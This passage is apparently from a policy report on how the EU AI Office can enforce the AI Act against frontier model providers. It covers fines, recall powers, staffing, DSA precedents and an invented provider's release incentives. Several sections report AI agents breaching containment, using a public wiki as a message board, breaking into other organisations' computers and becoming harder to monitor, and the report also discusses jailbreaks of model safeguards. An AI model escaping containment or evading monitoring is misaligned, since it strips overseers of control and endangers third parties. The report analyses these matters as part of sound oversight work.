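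The 2026 amendment complicates the comparison because it gave the AI Office stronger powers over AI systems. Under the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 75* page, the AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own model, such as P's chatbot if it runs on M.

| | Models | AI systems built on the provider's own model | Very large platforms under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|
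| Approval before release | No | Only for certain high-risk systems | No |
| Interim measures | Before proceedings open, on a disputed legal basis | Provisional bans if the provider does not correct a problem | During proceedings |
| On-site inspections | No | Yes | Yes |
| Periodic penalty payments | Mentioned, but without rules | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover | 3% for most breaches | 6% of turnover |

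Periodic penalty payments are sums that a company owes for each day it fails to comply. Article 101 and the procedural rules mention them in passing, but neither gives the Commission the power to impose them. Uuk noted that the grounds, the procedure and the maximum are missing, and asked the Commission to add them. The Commission did not, and it is doubtful whether an implementing regulation could have created a new penalty.

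The AI Act's lack of daily penalties weakens any request to withdraw a model. Under the DSA, the Commission can charge a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay, which for P would be about EUR 2.7 million a day. Under the AI Act, P can only expect a single fine at the end of a long procedure, and if M earns enough in the meantime, P may profit by waiting. A fine that grows with the length of the infringement reduces this incentive but doesn't remove it.

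The AI Office's powers over AI systems could partly make up for its weaker powers over models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a* lets the Office enter business premises in the EU, copy records and order a company to keep documents when it investigates an AI system. It could therefore inspect P's offices in a case about the chatbot. It may use what it finds "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which arguably includes a case about M, since Chapter V is in the same regulation. But an inspection needs a stated subject and purpose, and a court would probably object if the chatbot case were only a pretext for investigating M.

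This route is limited because taking P's chatbot off the market would not affect other companies that use M in their own products. The chatbot may also comply with all the rules for AI systems, because these mostly do not concern systemic risk.

### If Provider P releases model M anyway

Suppose that P, in the invented example, releases M in the EU despite the two successful attacks, and argues in its Model Report that the observed rate is below its limit. The likely steps are these, with durations that are estimates wherever the law sets no period:

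| Step | Rules on timing | Likely duration |
|---|---|---|
| Informal dialogue about the Model Report | None | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Request for P's test records | The Commission sets the deadline | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Evaluation of M by outside experts | The AI Office consults the Board first, and the Commission sets a deadline for access | 1 to 3 months |
| Request to restrict or withdraw M | At least 10 working days for P to comment, unless urgent | 3 to 6 weeks |
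| Proceedings for a fine | At least 21 days for P to answer preliminary findings | A year or more |
| Court case | P has two months to bring it | Two years or more |

If the steps happened in this order, M would stay on sale for two and a half to six months before P received a formal request to restrict it. The AI Office could shorten this by asking for documents and access at the same time. P could end the case at almost any point by offering commitments, which is the most likely outcome if the evaluation goes badly for it.

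The estimate for the fine is cautious. According to Christoph, the Commission opened its first DSA case within months of gaining its powers, but none of the early proceedings led to a fine within a year.

If the AI Office learned that criminals were already using M to attack hospitals, it could ask P to suspend M within days, under Article 93 or as an interim measure. Urgency would be easy to show. For an interim measure, the AI Office would also have to show a prima facie infringement. P's documents would be very useful for this, because they show that P set the limit, that its own tests did not show M met it, and that P released M without adding any safeguards.

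The maximum fine of EUR 600 million is about eleven days of P's turnover. The actual fine would probably be lower if nobody had been harmed and P had cooperated. P would find it hard to deny that it acted intentionally or at least negligently, because its records show that it knew the result was inconclusive. P could still argue that it was reasonable to believe Article 55 allowed the release.

P could challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the EU, where the General Court would hear the case first. Article 101 gives the Court unlimited jurisdiction over fines, so it could cancel, reduce or increase the fine, though increases are rare.

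For other decisions, such as a request to withdraw M, the Court can only review whether the Commission acted lawfully. In technically complex cases, EU judges usually leave the Commission some discretion, but they check that its evidence is accurate, reliable and consistent and that it supports the conclusion. The AI Office's tests would have to withstand the same questions as P's, such as whether 3,000 attempts were independent. P could also argue that the rule on interim measures has no basis in the Act and ask the Court to set it aside.

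Challenging the Commission's decision in court does not suspend it. P would have to ask the judges for a suspension and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm. EU courts seldom accept lost income as irreparable harm, especially for a company of P's size, so M would probably stay off the market during the case. If P won, it could sell M again, but it could recover its losses only if it proved that the Commission had committed a sufficiently serious breach of EU law.

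## What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The only formal power the AI Office has publicly used since 2 August 2026 is the request for information. It has sent requests to more than 30 companies and asked OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped from tests. Formal proceedings against those two may follow, but the only evidence for this is press reports that cite unnamed sources.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
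|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's enforcement powers begin | The Act |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | Confirmed by the Commission; a lawyer for providers gives the exact day |
| 10 September | The EU's cybersecurity agency is testing two frontier models | Commission spokesman |
| 11 September | The Commission mentions recalling models "in extreme cases" | Commission spokesman |
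| 9 October | The Scientific Panel holds a special meeting on loss of control | Commission |
| October | The AI Office sends requests to OpenAI and Anthropic | Press reports at first; the Commission confirmed the requests in November |
| 4 December | Bloomberg reports that formal proceedings may open in December or January | Unnamed sources only |

### Compliance dialogues

The AI Office began talking to providers a year before it could compel them to act. Since August 2025, it has received information from them and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how they assess and mitigate systemic risks, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission expected these talks to continue after 2 August 2026 and, if anything, intensify.

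Companies could decide how much to reveal. *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that in March 2026 an AI Office official complained that larger providers were hesitant to share information, while some smaller ones had been forthcoming. The hesitation extended to the mandatory summary of training data. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, remembers the Office's approach in that period as "very cooperative". Both accounts can be right, since the Office could be cooperative and still receive little information.

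The Commission has not published which companies took part, what the Office asked them or what they changed. A company that struggled to justify a release would probably first hear the Office's doubts in such a dialogue. If it then postponed the model or added a safeguard, outsiders might never find out why.

### The first requests for information

Mätzler dates the first formal requests to 24 August and says they were titled "Simple request for information". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, confirmed that week that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time. She described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

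The requests had two strands. One concerned safety and security, and went to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen listed the main topics:

- How do providers protect a model and its physical infrastructure, so that neither people nor an AI can steal it?
- How much access do they give outside evaluators, and what do they do with safety recommendations from outside?
- How do they monitor the use of a model once it is available to the public?

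The other strand, on copyright, went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

Press accounts differ on which questions went to more than 30 companies. Euractiv reports that it was the copyright questions. Reuters, in a 9 October story carried by Dunya News as *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), reports that it was the safety questions, with copyright following later. Euractiv's version is more plausible, because few companies have a model with systemic risk. It also fits Mätzler's account that providers of such models received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

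The safety requests seem to have gone mainly to companies that were not yet in dialogue with the Office. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in very close contact with some. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, gave the news agency Agence Europe a similar explanation. A company that received a request in August was therefore not necessarily under suspicion, as the Office may just have known less about it.

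The Commission has not named the recipients of the requests. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether they had received one. Virkkunen confirmed to Reuters that Chinese companies had. These companies fit the description of companies outside the dialogue, since the large Chinese developers have not signed the Code.

The word "simple" in the title may have a legal meaning. In EU competition law, a company can be fined for giving a misleading answer to a simple request, but not for ignoring it. To compel a reply, the Commission must adopt a formal decision. Euractiv describes a similar sequence for the AI Act: if a company did not reply, the Commission would send a second request, and only then would the company risk a fine for not responding. Article 101 does not make this distinction, so the gentler first step may be the Commission's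 own choice.

The topics Virkkunen described concern whether safeguards work. She did not mention any question about how a company had decided that a model's remaining risk was acceptable. The additional questions on Article 55 may have covered this, but the Commission has not published the requests. By 9 October the Commission had received replies, and Virkkunen told Reuters she was assessing them.

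### Complaints and whistleblowers

When its powers began, the AI Office announced three channels through which outsiders can report possible breaches. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists all three. One of them, the general complaint tool, covers only AI systems that the Office supervises, so someone who believes a model is too dangerous would have to use one of the other two.

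One complaints channel is for downstream providers, the companies that build AI systems on somebody else's model. They can complain about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, including a failure to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks them to give reasons and, where possible, evidence. They must identify themselves, although the Commission promises to treat complaints confidentially. A downstream provider is well placed to notice that a model's safeguards fail in use, but would find it much harder to show that the developer had misjudged the overall risk, because it does not normally see the developer's test results.

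The other is the whistleblower tool, which the Commission had already launched at the end of November 2025, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management can use it. It is the only one of the three routes that accepts anonymous reports, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. It is probably the more useful channel for a case of unacceptable risk, because an employee may know that a company's tests were inconclusive or that managers loosened a limit shortly before a release.

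### The warning about recalls

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board, and the Commission confirmed to Reuters that the company had filed an incident report. Regnier declined to say when the report arrived. The date matters because providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, and OpenAI's leadership had reportedly known about the episode for weeks before confirming it publicly. Regnier said incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to state precisely what measures a company planned to take.

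At the Commission's daily briefing on 11 September, a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents. Regnier replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He said the Commission could evaluate models and require companies to reduce risks, and could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models "in extreme cases and where necessary". Cornelißen, who quotes these remarks from AFP, considers it new for the Commission to raise recalls publicly in connection with specific incidents.

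Regnier was describing what Article 93 allows, and the Commission had not decided to use it. He did not name a model for recall or explain what would make a case extreme. The Commission also declined to comment on which versions of the models were available in the EU, according to Cornelißen.

The incidents that prompted the question arose from the companies' own activities, mostly tests, so to justify a recall the Commission would need to show that a version on the EU market was also dangerous.

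The Commission repeated this message in October. *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (Digital Journal, 2026), an AFP story, reported the EU's position that the Act was powerful enough because companies had to assess and mitigate risks under threat of large fines or even bans.

### The inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic

In mid-September the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, but it had not said whether it had sent either company a formal request. Both had handed over documents voluntarily. According to Constantin's summary, Euronews reported on 14 October that the AI Office had found these documents insufficient and had sent both companies requests for information.

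Virkkunen named neither company in her two speeches that month. On 9 October she told the Scientific Panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, and that one topic was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In Dublin on 14 October she again listed security, external evaluation and monitoring of use. Constantin noted that The Next Web had not independently verified the Euronews report, so at that point the claim that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests still rested on press reports.

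The Commission confirmed it on 25 November, in the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office had asked the two companies about:

- every instance in which their models had breached containment;
- whether the EU was affected;
- what they had changed in their risk assessment and their safety and security practices as a result.

The Commission may have sent the companies more than one round of questions. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a November article in Rapporteur, which reported that the Commission had asked the companies for "additional information". The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. If that is true of a company's models, any argument for acceptable risk that depends on monitoring them becomes weaker.

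The question about changed practices bears most directly on the acceptance determination. A company that changed nothing after its models broke into other organisations' computers would have to explain why its earlier conclusion that the risk was acceptable still held. If it made many changes, they would show the Office possible gaps in its earlier assessment. But the Office should not treat each change as an admission, because companies would soon stop volunteering improvements.

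According to Stanciuc, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January. Bloomberg cited people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the companies' replies.

The two statements are compatible, because officials can prepare a case while they read the replies. Some headlines in October described the companies as already under formal investigation, which is misleading because the Commission had not announced any proceedings as of 6 December. Opening proceedings would not establish that either company had broken the law.

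### Which models the EU has tested

The AI Office has not published an evaluation of any model, or announced that it has begun one under Article 92. The only tests the Commission has confirmed are by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

Before August, companies could decide whether to give EU institutions access to their models. OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, while Anthropic was under pressure to let EU institutions use Claude Mythos. Anthropic also declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier responded that once the Office had its powers, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed".

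Anthropic had offered ENISA access by June (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). Testing started much later, and on 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 alongside OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (The Next Web, *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*). OpenAI had previously given the agency GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, 2026, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*).

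Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* describes months of negotiations with Anthropic and reports that ENISA did not get access to the newer version 5.1. Regnier credited "constructive collaboration" with the company, which suggests the Commission obtained access by agreement rather than by using its power to demand it.

The Commission has not said whether ENISA received versions without safeguards, and it has not published any results. ENISA's field is cybersecurity, so its tests probably cover only one of the Code's four specified risks.

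It is also uncertain how much legal use the AI Office could make of ENISA's results. The Commission needs an evaluation under Article 92 before it can request mitigation measures, and a provider could object that tests arranged by agreement with another agency do not count as one. The AI Office could avoid this dispute by running its own evaluation, perhaps with ENISA's help. The Office has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as Lead Scientific Adviser to support its testing and evaluation.

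### The Scientific Panel

The Commission appointed the panel's 60 independent experts in June for two-year terms, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel, whose tasks include advising on how to evaluate and classify models.

The panel had held its first meeting by early August. On 9 October it held a special session on loss-of-control incidents, how far developers can still monitor their models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors. The European Commission lists these topics on its page about the panel. The panel then contributed questions to the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which is its clearest effect on enforcement so far.

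On 23 November, almost six months after its members were appointed, the panel held its second regular meeting. The AI Office briefed members on its first enforcement actions, and they were still discussing the scope of the panel's initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control.

The Commission has not reported any qualified alert, which is a formal warning the scientific panel can send about a specific model. A simple majority of the panel must approve an alert, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, so at least 31 of the 60 experts would have to agree if all of them voted.

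The absence of an alert is weak evidence that the models are safe. Much of the evidence about a model's risks is in its provider's files, which the panel does not automatically see. An alert about OpenAI or Anthropic would have added little in October, since the Office was already questioning both companies. An alert would be more useful if the Office were not yet looking at a model or were reluctant to act.

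### Decisions the Commission has not announced

As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had not published a finding that any model's systemic risk was unacceptable, or that a provider had wrongly judged its model's risk acceptable. It had also not announced any request for measures under Article 93 or any fine on a model provider.

The spokesperson's statement to Bloomberg is good evidence for OpenAI and Anthropic, but it does not cover other companies. For those companies, the conclusion rests on the Commission's silence and on what its critics are asking for. Uuk reports that The Future Society and other organisations wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to make sure the information requests lead to further steps, from evaluations to market removal and fines. They would be unlikely to have asked for this if they had known the Commission was already taking those steps.

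Some measures could more easily have gone unreported than others. Customers would quickly notice if a widely used model disappeared from the EU market, and a listed company would probably have to tell its investors about a large fine. But a request to improve a filter could remain confidential for months. If a provider held back a model because it had failed the provider's own criteria, even the AI Office might not know.

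## Whether enforcement is credible

The threat of enforcement deters a provider only if the provider believes that the AI Office can find out when a provider has released a model without showing that its risks are acceptable, can prove this well enough to survive a court case, and will then make the provider lose more than it gains from the release. The Office has publicly used only its power to request information so far. Most of the evidence therefore comes from its staffing, the Commission's record under the Digital Services Act (DSA), and calculations of what a provider could earn and lose.

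### Noticing a failed showing

The unit that evaluates the most advanced models had 36 staff in late July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Pisonero Hernández reports that in June Virkkunen told the European Parliament that this unit, the AI safety unit, had over 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds, out of more than 140 in the whole Office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

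Critics want far more staff. Christoph cites a report by the non-profit Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the compliance and safety units need at least 200 people between them, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. If the Commission fills every new post and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, a little over half of Voss's minimum.

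The drafters of the safety chapter expected 5 to 15 providers, so a unit of 36 people would have between two and seven for each. Its staff have to read the Frameworks and Model Reports, follow up incidents, run evaluations and prepare cases. That is probably enough people to read a report closely and ask good questions about it, but not to repeat many of the tests.

Hiring more people is hard for reasons that have little to do with AI. In autumn 2025, Transformer found salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000 in the Office's job advertisements, while technical staff at the top companies can earn seven figures. Recruitment took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Only EU citizens could apply, and one consultant described an unwritten preference for a balance of nationalities. The Office then had more than 125 staff and planned to add 35 by the end of 2025, which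 would have brought it to about 160. The following June it had "more than 140", which suggests that it hired fewer people than planned or that some staff left.

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has grown much faster than the AI Office. It had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs and pay them more than the usual civil service rates. It started with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's EUR 46.5 million. At least two of the Office's staff moved there in 2025. But the Institute has no law to enforce, so its staff can spend all their time on the models. The comparison mostly shows that a government can recruit technical specialists if it relaxes its rules on pay and nationality.

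The Commission can also pay outside experts to do the testing. Christoph thinks the pool of people qualified to assess frontier models is even smaller than the Office's staff. Many of them probably also work for developers. For example, before Anthropic released its model Fable 5 in June 2026, several private organisations and the UK institute spent weeks trying to break its safeguards.

With so few staff, the Office depends on what providers report about themselves. This was one of the main complaints in the November open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk's summary, the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations, and the EU should be able to verify claims such as those about training compute and test results.

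The RubyGems incident of May 2026, which OpenAI did not report, supports the complaint. According to Cornelißen, researchers made it public on 11 September. Outsiders did detect the incident, but the Commission apparently had to wait four months for them to do so.

In the invented example, Provider P would be easy to catch because it reports its results honestly. Its Model Report for model M would show two successful attacks in 3,000 attempts alongside a limit of 1 in 1,000, and anyone at the Office could see the problem in an afternoon. A company that ran only 50 tests, or described unfavourable results vaguely, would be harder to catch.

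### Proving it

Once M is on sale, the Office can attack its safeguards as any customer could. By the same 5% standard, two successful attacks in 300 independent attempts are enough to show that M exceeds P's limit of 0.1%. If M's true failure rate were 1%, ten times the limit, the Office would have about an 80% chance of seeing at least two. If the true rate were 0.2%, twice the limit, even 3,000 attempts would give it only about a 39% chance of getting the seven successes it would need. Even a small office could therefore easily prove a gross failure, but a narrow one would be difficult to prove, and more staff would help only a little.

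This works because P put a number in its Framework. Against a provider with vaguer criteria, the Office would more likely have to argue that the risk assessment itself was poor. The DSA offers a precedent. It requires very large platforms to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks and to mitigate them, which is close to what Article 55 requires of model providers. In May 2026 the Commission fined the online marketplace Temu for its risk assessment alone. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service, and had seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal goods.

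The Commission used Temu's own reports, its answers to two formal requests for information, data from customs authorities, and a mystery shopping exercise in which an independent organisation bought and tested products from Temu. The AI Office could also gather evidence of this kind. The Commission called the failure to assess risks properly "a particularly serious infringement". In July it fined AliExpress, another marketplace, for failing both to assess and to mitigate risk, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026).

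The AliExpress fine is an imperfect precedent because the law sets a basic safety test that a phone charger either passes or fails, and no such test exists for a model's safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* quotes AliExpress as saying that it had a "sound risk management framework" and that the fine was disproportionate, and a model provider would say the same.

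The EU courts have not yet ruled on a DSA fine, so nobody knows how closely they will examine the Commission's view of a risk assessment. They have mostly supported the Commission in disputes about which platforms the strictest rules cover. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) lists defeats in the General Court for Zalando, Amazon and Stripchat. Amazon won a temporary order postponing one of its duties, but the Court of Justice overturned the order on appeal.

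### The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act

The Commission's cases against very large platforms have been slow.

| Company | Proceedings opened | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | December 2023 | Fine of EUR 120 million, December 2025 | 24 months |
| AliExpress | March 2024 | Fine of EUR 550 million, July 2026 | 28 months |
| Temu | October 2024 | Fine of EUR 200 million, May 2026 | 19 months |
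| Meta, on scam advertisements | April 2024 | Preliminary findings, December 2026 | 31 months, no decision yet |

The Commission issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act (DSA) a little over two years after the act's strictest rules began to apply. At the same pace, the first fine on a model provider would come in late 2028. The Commission then issued two more DSA fines within eight months, each larger than the last, so enforcement that starts slowly can speed up. But the DSA team is better staffed than the one overseeing model providers. Virkkunen promised that the DSA team would grow to 200 people, according to an opinion piece in the European Business Review.

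The fines have been far below the ceiling. Eunews (2026) reports that the AliExpress fine was under 1% of the EUR 120 billion turnover of its parent, Alibaba, and that the Commission counted the novelty of the DSA in the company's favour. The share was about 0.46%, roughly a thirteenth of the 6% the law allows. If P were fined the same fraction of its ceiling, it would pay about EUR 46 million instead of EUR 600 million. The AI Act is newer than the DSA, so the first model provider to face a fine could also cite the law's novelty to seek a lower one.

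The Commission also settles cases. On 30 November 2026, Meta avoided a fine by promising to make it easier for users to report illegal posts (CNA, *Meta avoids EU fine after pledge to make reporting illicit posts easier*, 2026). Three days later, the Commission issued preliminary findings against the company over scam advertisements, objecting that the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026).

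There is some evidence that fines change what companies do. X submitted a plan to correct its breaches, which the Commission accepted in July 2026. Temu's plan followed in October. Its five measures include a risk analysis specific to its platform and "reliable metrics" for whether its safeguards work (The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026)). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment, so the first proper one should arrive in February 2027, 28 months after the case opened. Meanwhile, the Commission has made a second set of preliminary findings. *Temu faces EU fine of up to 6%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Temu closes individual stores that sell unsafe goods, while their traders keep selling through other stores.

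Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, doubts that fines alone will do much. He points out that technology companies have paid fines for a decade without changing their business, which is unsurprising when Alphabet takes in $1.3 billion a day. He wants the Commission to specify product changes and have independent monitors check them.

The Commission got its quickest result by threatening to suspend a product. In April 2024 it told TikTok that it intended to suspend a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and TikTok suspended the scheme itself two days later. But this is one case, and TikTok could easily give up such a minor product, whereas a company would fight much harder for its best model.

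### Pressure from Washington and from European governments

The providers that matter most here are American, and in September 2026 the US government announced that it would join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn X's fine under the Digital Services Act, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*. Fining OpenAI or Anthropic, or ordering either to withdraw a model, would probably bring a stronger reaction.

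The record so far is consistent with some caution towards American companies. The two largest DSA fines went to Chinese platforms. The Commission finished its case against Temu in 19 months, while a case it opened against Meta six months earlier is still undecided. The Temu case may have been faster because it is easier to prove that a charger is dangerous than that a company's measures against scam advertisers are inadequate. The Commission hasn't exempted American companies, since it fined X and issued preliminary findings against Meta in July as well as December.

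The Commission also gained power over OpenAI under the Digital Services Act in August 2026, when it designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine. For risks that come from ChatGPT, it can now threaten fines of up to 6% of turnover and daily penalties, neither of which is available for models under the AI Act. This power doesn't help with a provider whose chatbot the Commission has not designated, or with a model that OpenAI sells only to businesses.

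American politics may become less hostile to the Act. Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concerns about AI, and that Brussels now hopes for agreement on global rules. But the same president still controls most of the tools of trade pressure.

European governments have their own reasons to hesitate about withdrawing a model, though this is an inference from their position and they have not said so. Most of the leading models come from the United States or China. A government whose agencies and companies depend on one of them would not welcome its removal, and might worry that attackers elsewhere would still have it. ENISA spent months negotiating for access to Mythos, which shows how much EU institutions want these models for their own defence. The member states have no vote on a request to withdraw a model,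 so their influence would be informal, and therefore harder to see or rule out.

Others push the Commission to be firmer. Stan mentions a letter of 18 May 2026 in which five members of the European Parliament raised the issue of the Office's resources. Two members, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, signed the open letter in November, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The signatories argue that enforcement would benefit European companies. None of these people can compel the Commission to act, but their pressure makes inaction more embarrassing.

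### How fast the US government acted in June 2026

The US government has already taken a frontier model off the market. It issued the order on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Chow (2026), *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order cited national security powers and told the company to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

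Anthropic switched the models off for customers everywhere that day because it saw no other way to be sure of complying with the order, although the order did not tell it to cut off Americans. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter, and calls the order unprecedented. Greenberg Traurig's law firm note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls.

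The reasons for the controls remain unclear. Anthropic wrote that the letter contained no details, but that the government seemed to have learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws that were already known, and it said other public models could find them without a jailbreak. By 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had still not explained them, and connects them to an earlier Pentagon decision to flag Anthropic as a supply chain risk. If that was the motive, the episode is weak evidence of how governments judge dangerous models.

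It shows that a government can remove a model within hours if the provider takes the order seriously. If P gains EUR 150 million a month, an invented figure, 19 days off the market would cost it about EUR 95 million, twice the fine that the AliExpress precedent suggests.

The AI Office could not copy the method, because it has to give reasons and normally hear the provider first, and a court can review its evidence. The EU courts would very likely annul an order based on an unexplained letter. The Office can skip the prior hearing in an emergency, but it would still need stronger evidence than one narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that applying that standard to every provider "would essentially halt all new model deployments", because no provider can yet prevent every jailbreak. The argument serves Anthropic's interests, but the point about jailbreaks is widely accepted, and any provider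 facing the AI Office would repeat it.

Anthropic also wrote that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. Article 93 comes fairly close to this, since it provides for reasons and a right to comment. The US government would find it awkward to object in principle to another government restricting a model over its safeguards, but it might do so anyway.

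### What Provider P gains and loses

In the invented example, suppose that P earns EUR 150 million a month from selling M in the EU and sees a 10% chance of the full EUR 600 million fine. The expected fine is EUR 60 million, or 12 days of those earnings. If P considered only this comparison, it would release M.

A higher chance of a fine helps less than one might expect. Even if P were certain of the maximum, the fine would equal four months' gain. How long M stays on sale matters more:

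| Time on sale before removal | P's gain | Chance of the full fine at which P breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | EUR 150 million | 25% |
| 2.5 months | EUR 375 million | 62.5% |
| 4 months | EUR 600 million | 100% |
| 6 months | EUR 900 million | None is high enough |

As estimated earlier, the Office would need two and a half to six months to formally request a restriction on M. For most of that range, P can expect a net gain unless it thinks the maximum fine is more likely than not, and nothing in the DSA record suggests that the maximum is that likely.

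This overstates the temptation in an ordinary case, because P could release M later. Suppose P could repair the safeguards in two months. Releasing M at once then gains P only two months of sales, or EUR 300 million. With a 10% chance of the full fine, P is still EUR 240 million better off on average than if it had waited. But if the Office removes M and P starts the repair only then, P loses two months of sales anyway, and the expected fine leaves it EUR 60 million worse off than if it had waited. With the same 10% chance of a fine, P does better to wait if it thinks removal is more than 80% likely. P could improve its position by repairing M while selling it, which would at least make M safer sooner.

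The risk to its reputation can also deter P. If P saw a 50% chance that a public case would cost it EUR 500 million in lost business, the expected loss of EUR 250 million plus the expected fine would slightly exceed the EUR 300 million gain. Banks and hospitals that build on M would care about such a case, but many consumers wouldn't, judging by how the large platforms have fared after their fines.

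The calculation assumes that P does not care about the harm M might do, which is unfair to most companies. It also leaves out claims for damages if criminals used M successfully. Both simplifications make release look more attractive than it is.

But the fine deters least when nobody knows how to make M's safeguards work, which is when the Code's rule matters most. P then faces a wait with no end date, and the gain from ignoring the rule keeps growing while the fine stays at 3% of turnover. In that case, only removing M from the market can make release unprofitable.

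### Whether providers should believe the threat

A provider has several good reasons to take the AI Office seriously. Christoph points out that one authority enforces the rules for models, while privacy law depends on 27 national authorities, some of them understaffed and inconsistent. The Office can therefore concentrate on a handful of companies. A signatory must send the Office a complete Model Report, including the company's own limit and results, and an employee who knows the report is misleading can tell the Office anonymously. The EU market is also too large for most companies to abandon over one model.

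The Commission's inquiries may deter violations before it reaches any decision. Christoph writes that platforms that might have treated the DSA as a formality changed course once they saw the Commission sending requests and publishing preliminary findings, though he gives no figures. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely. Still, in response to the Commission's remark about recalls, he advises companies that build on these models to list the models' availability in the EU as a separate project risk and to rehearse switching to a second provider. If many customers follow such advice, providers lose some business even without a recall.

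Any fine would probably be small and years away. The Commission has never used its power to remove a model from the market, and the unit that would have to justify removal has a few dozen people. The US government might also retaliate against enforcement.

The biggest weakness is that a provider can avoid a failed showing by setting a looser limit, which breaks no rule. P's two successes in 3,000 attempts are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 0.21%, so M would have passed if P had written 1 in 400 into its Framework instead of 1 in 1,000. The Office could object that the looser limit does not ensure acceptable risk, but it would have to argue about P's judgement, because P would have broken no commitment. For a company that wants to release a doubtful model, this is much easier than defying the Code.

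The threat of enforcement is probably credible against a provider whose safeguards plainly fail, especially once somebody has been hurt. The Commission could easily get evidence and show urgency, and few governments would defend the company. The threat is weak against a provider like P, whose model narrowly fails a limit the provider chose for itself. The Commission could strengthen it without new legislation by announcing that it will ask for a restriction whenever a provider's own report shows a missed limit. It would also have to scrutinize the limits closely, or companies would respond by writing looser ones.
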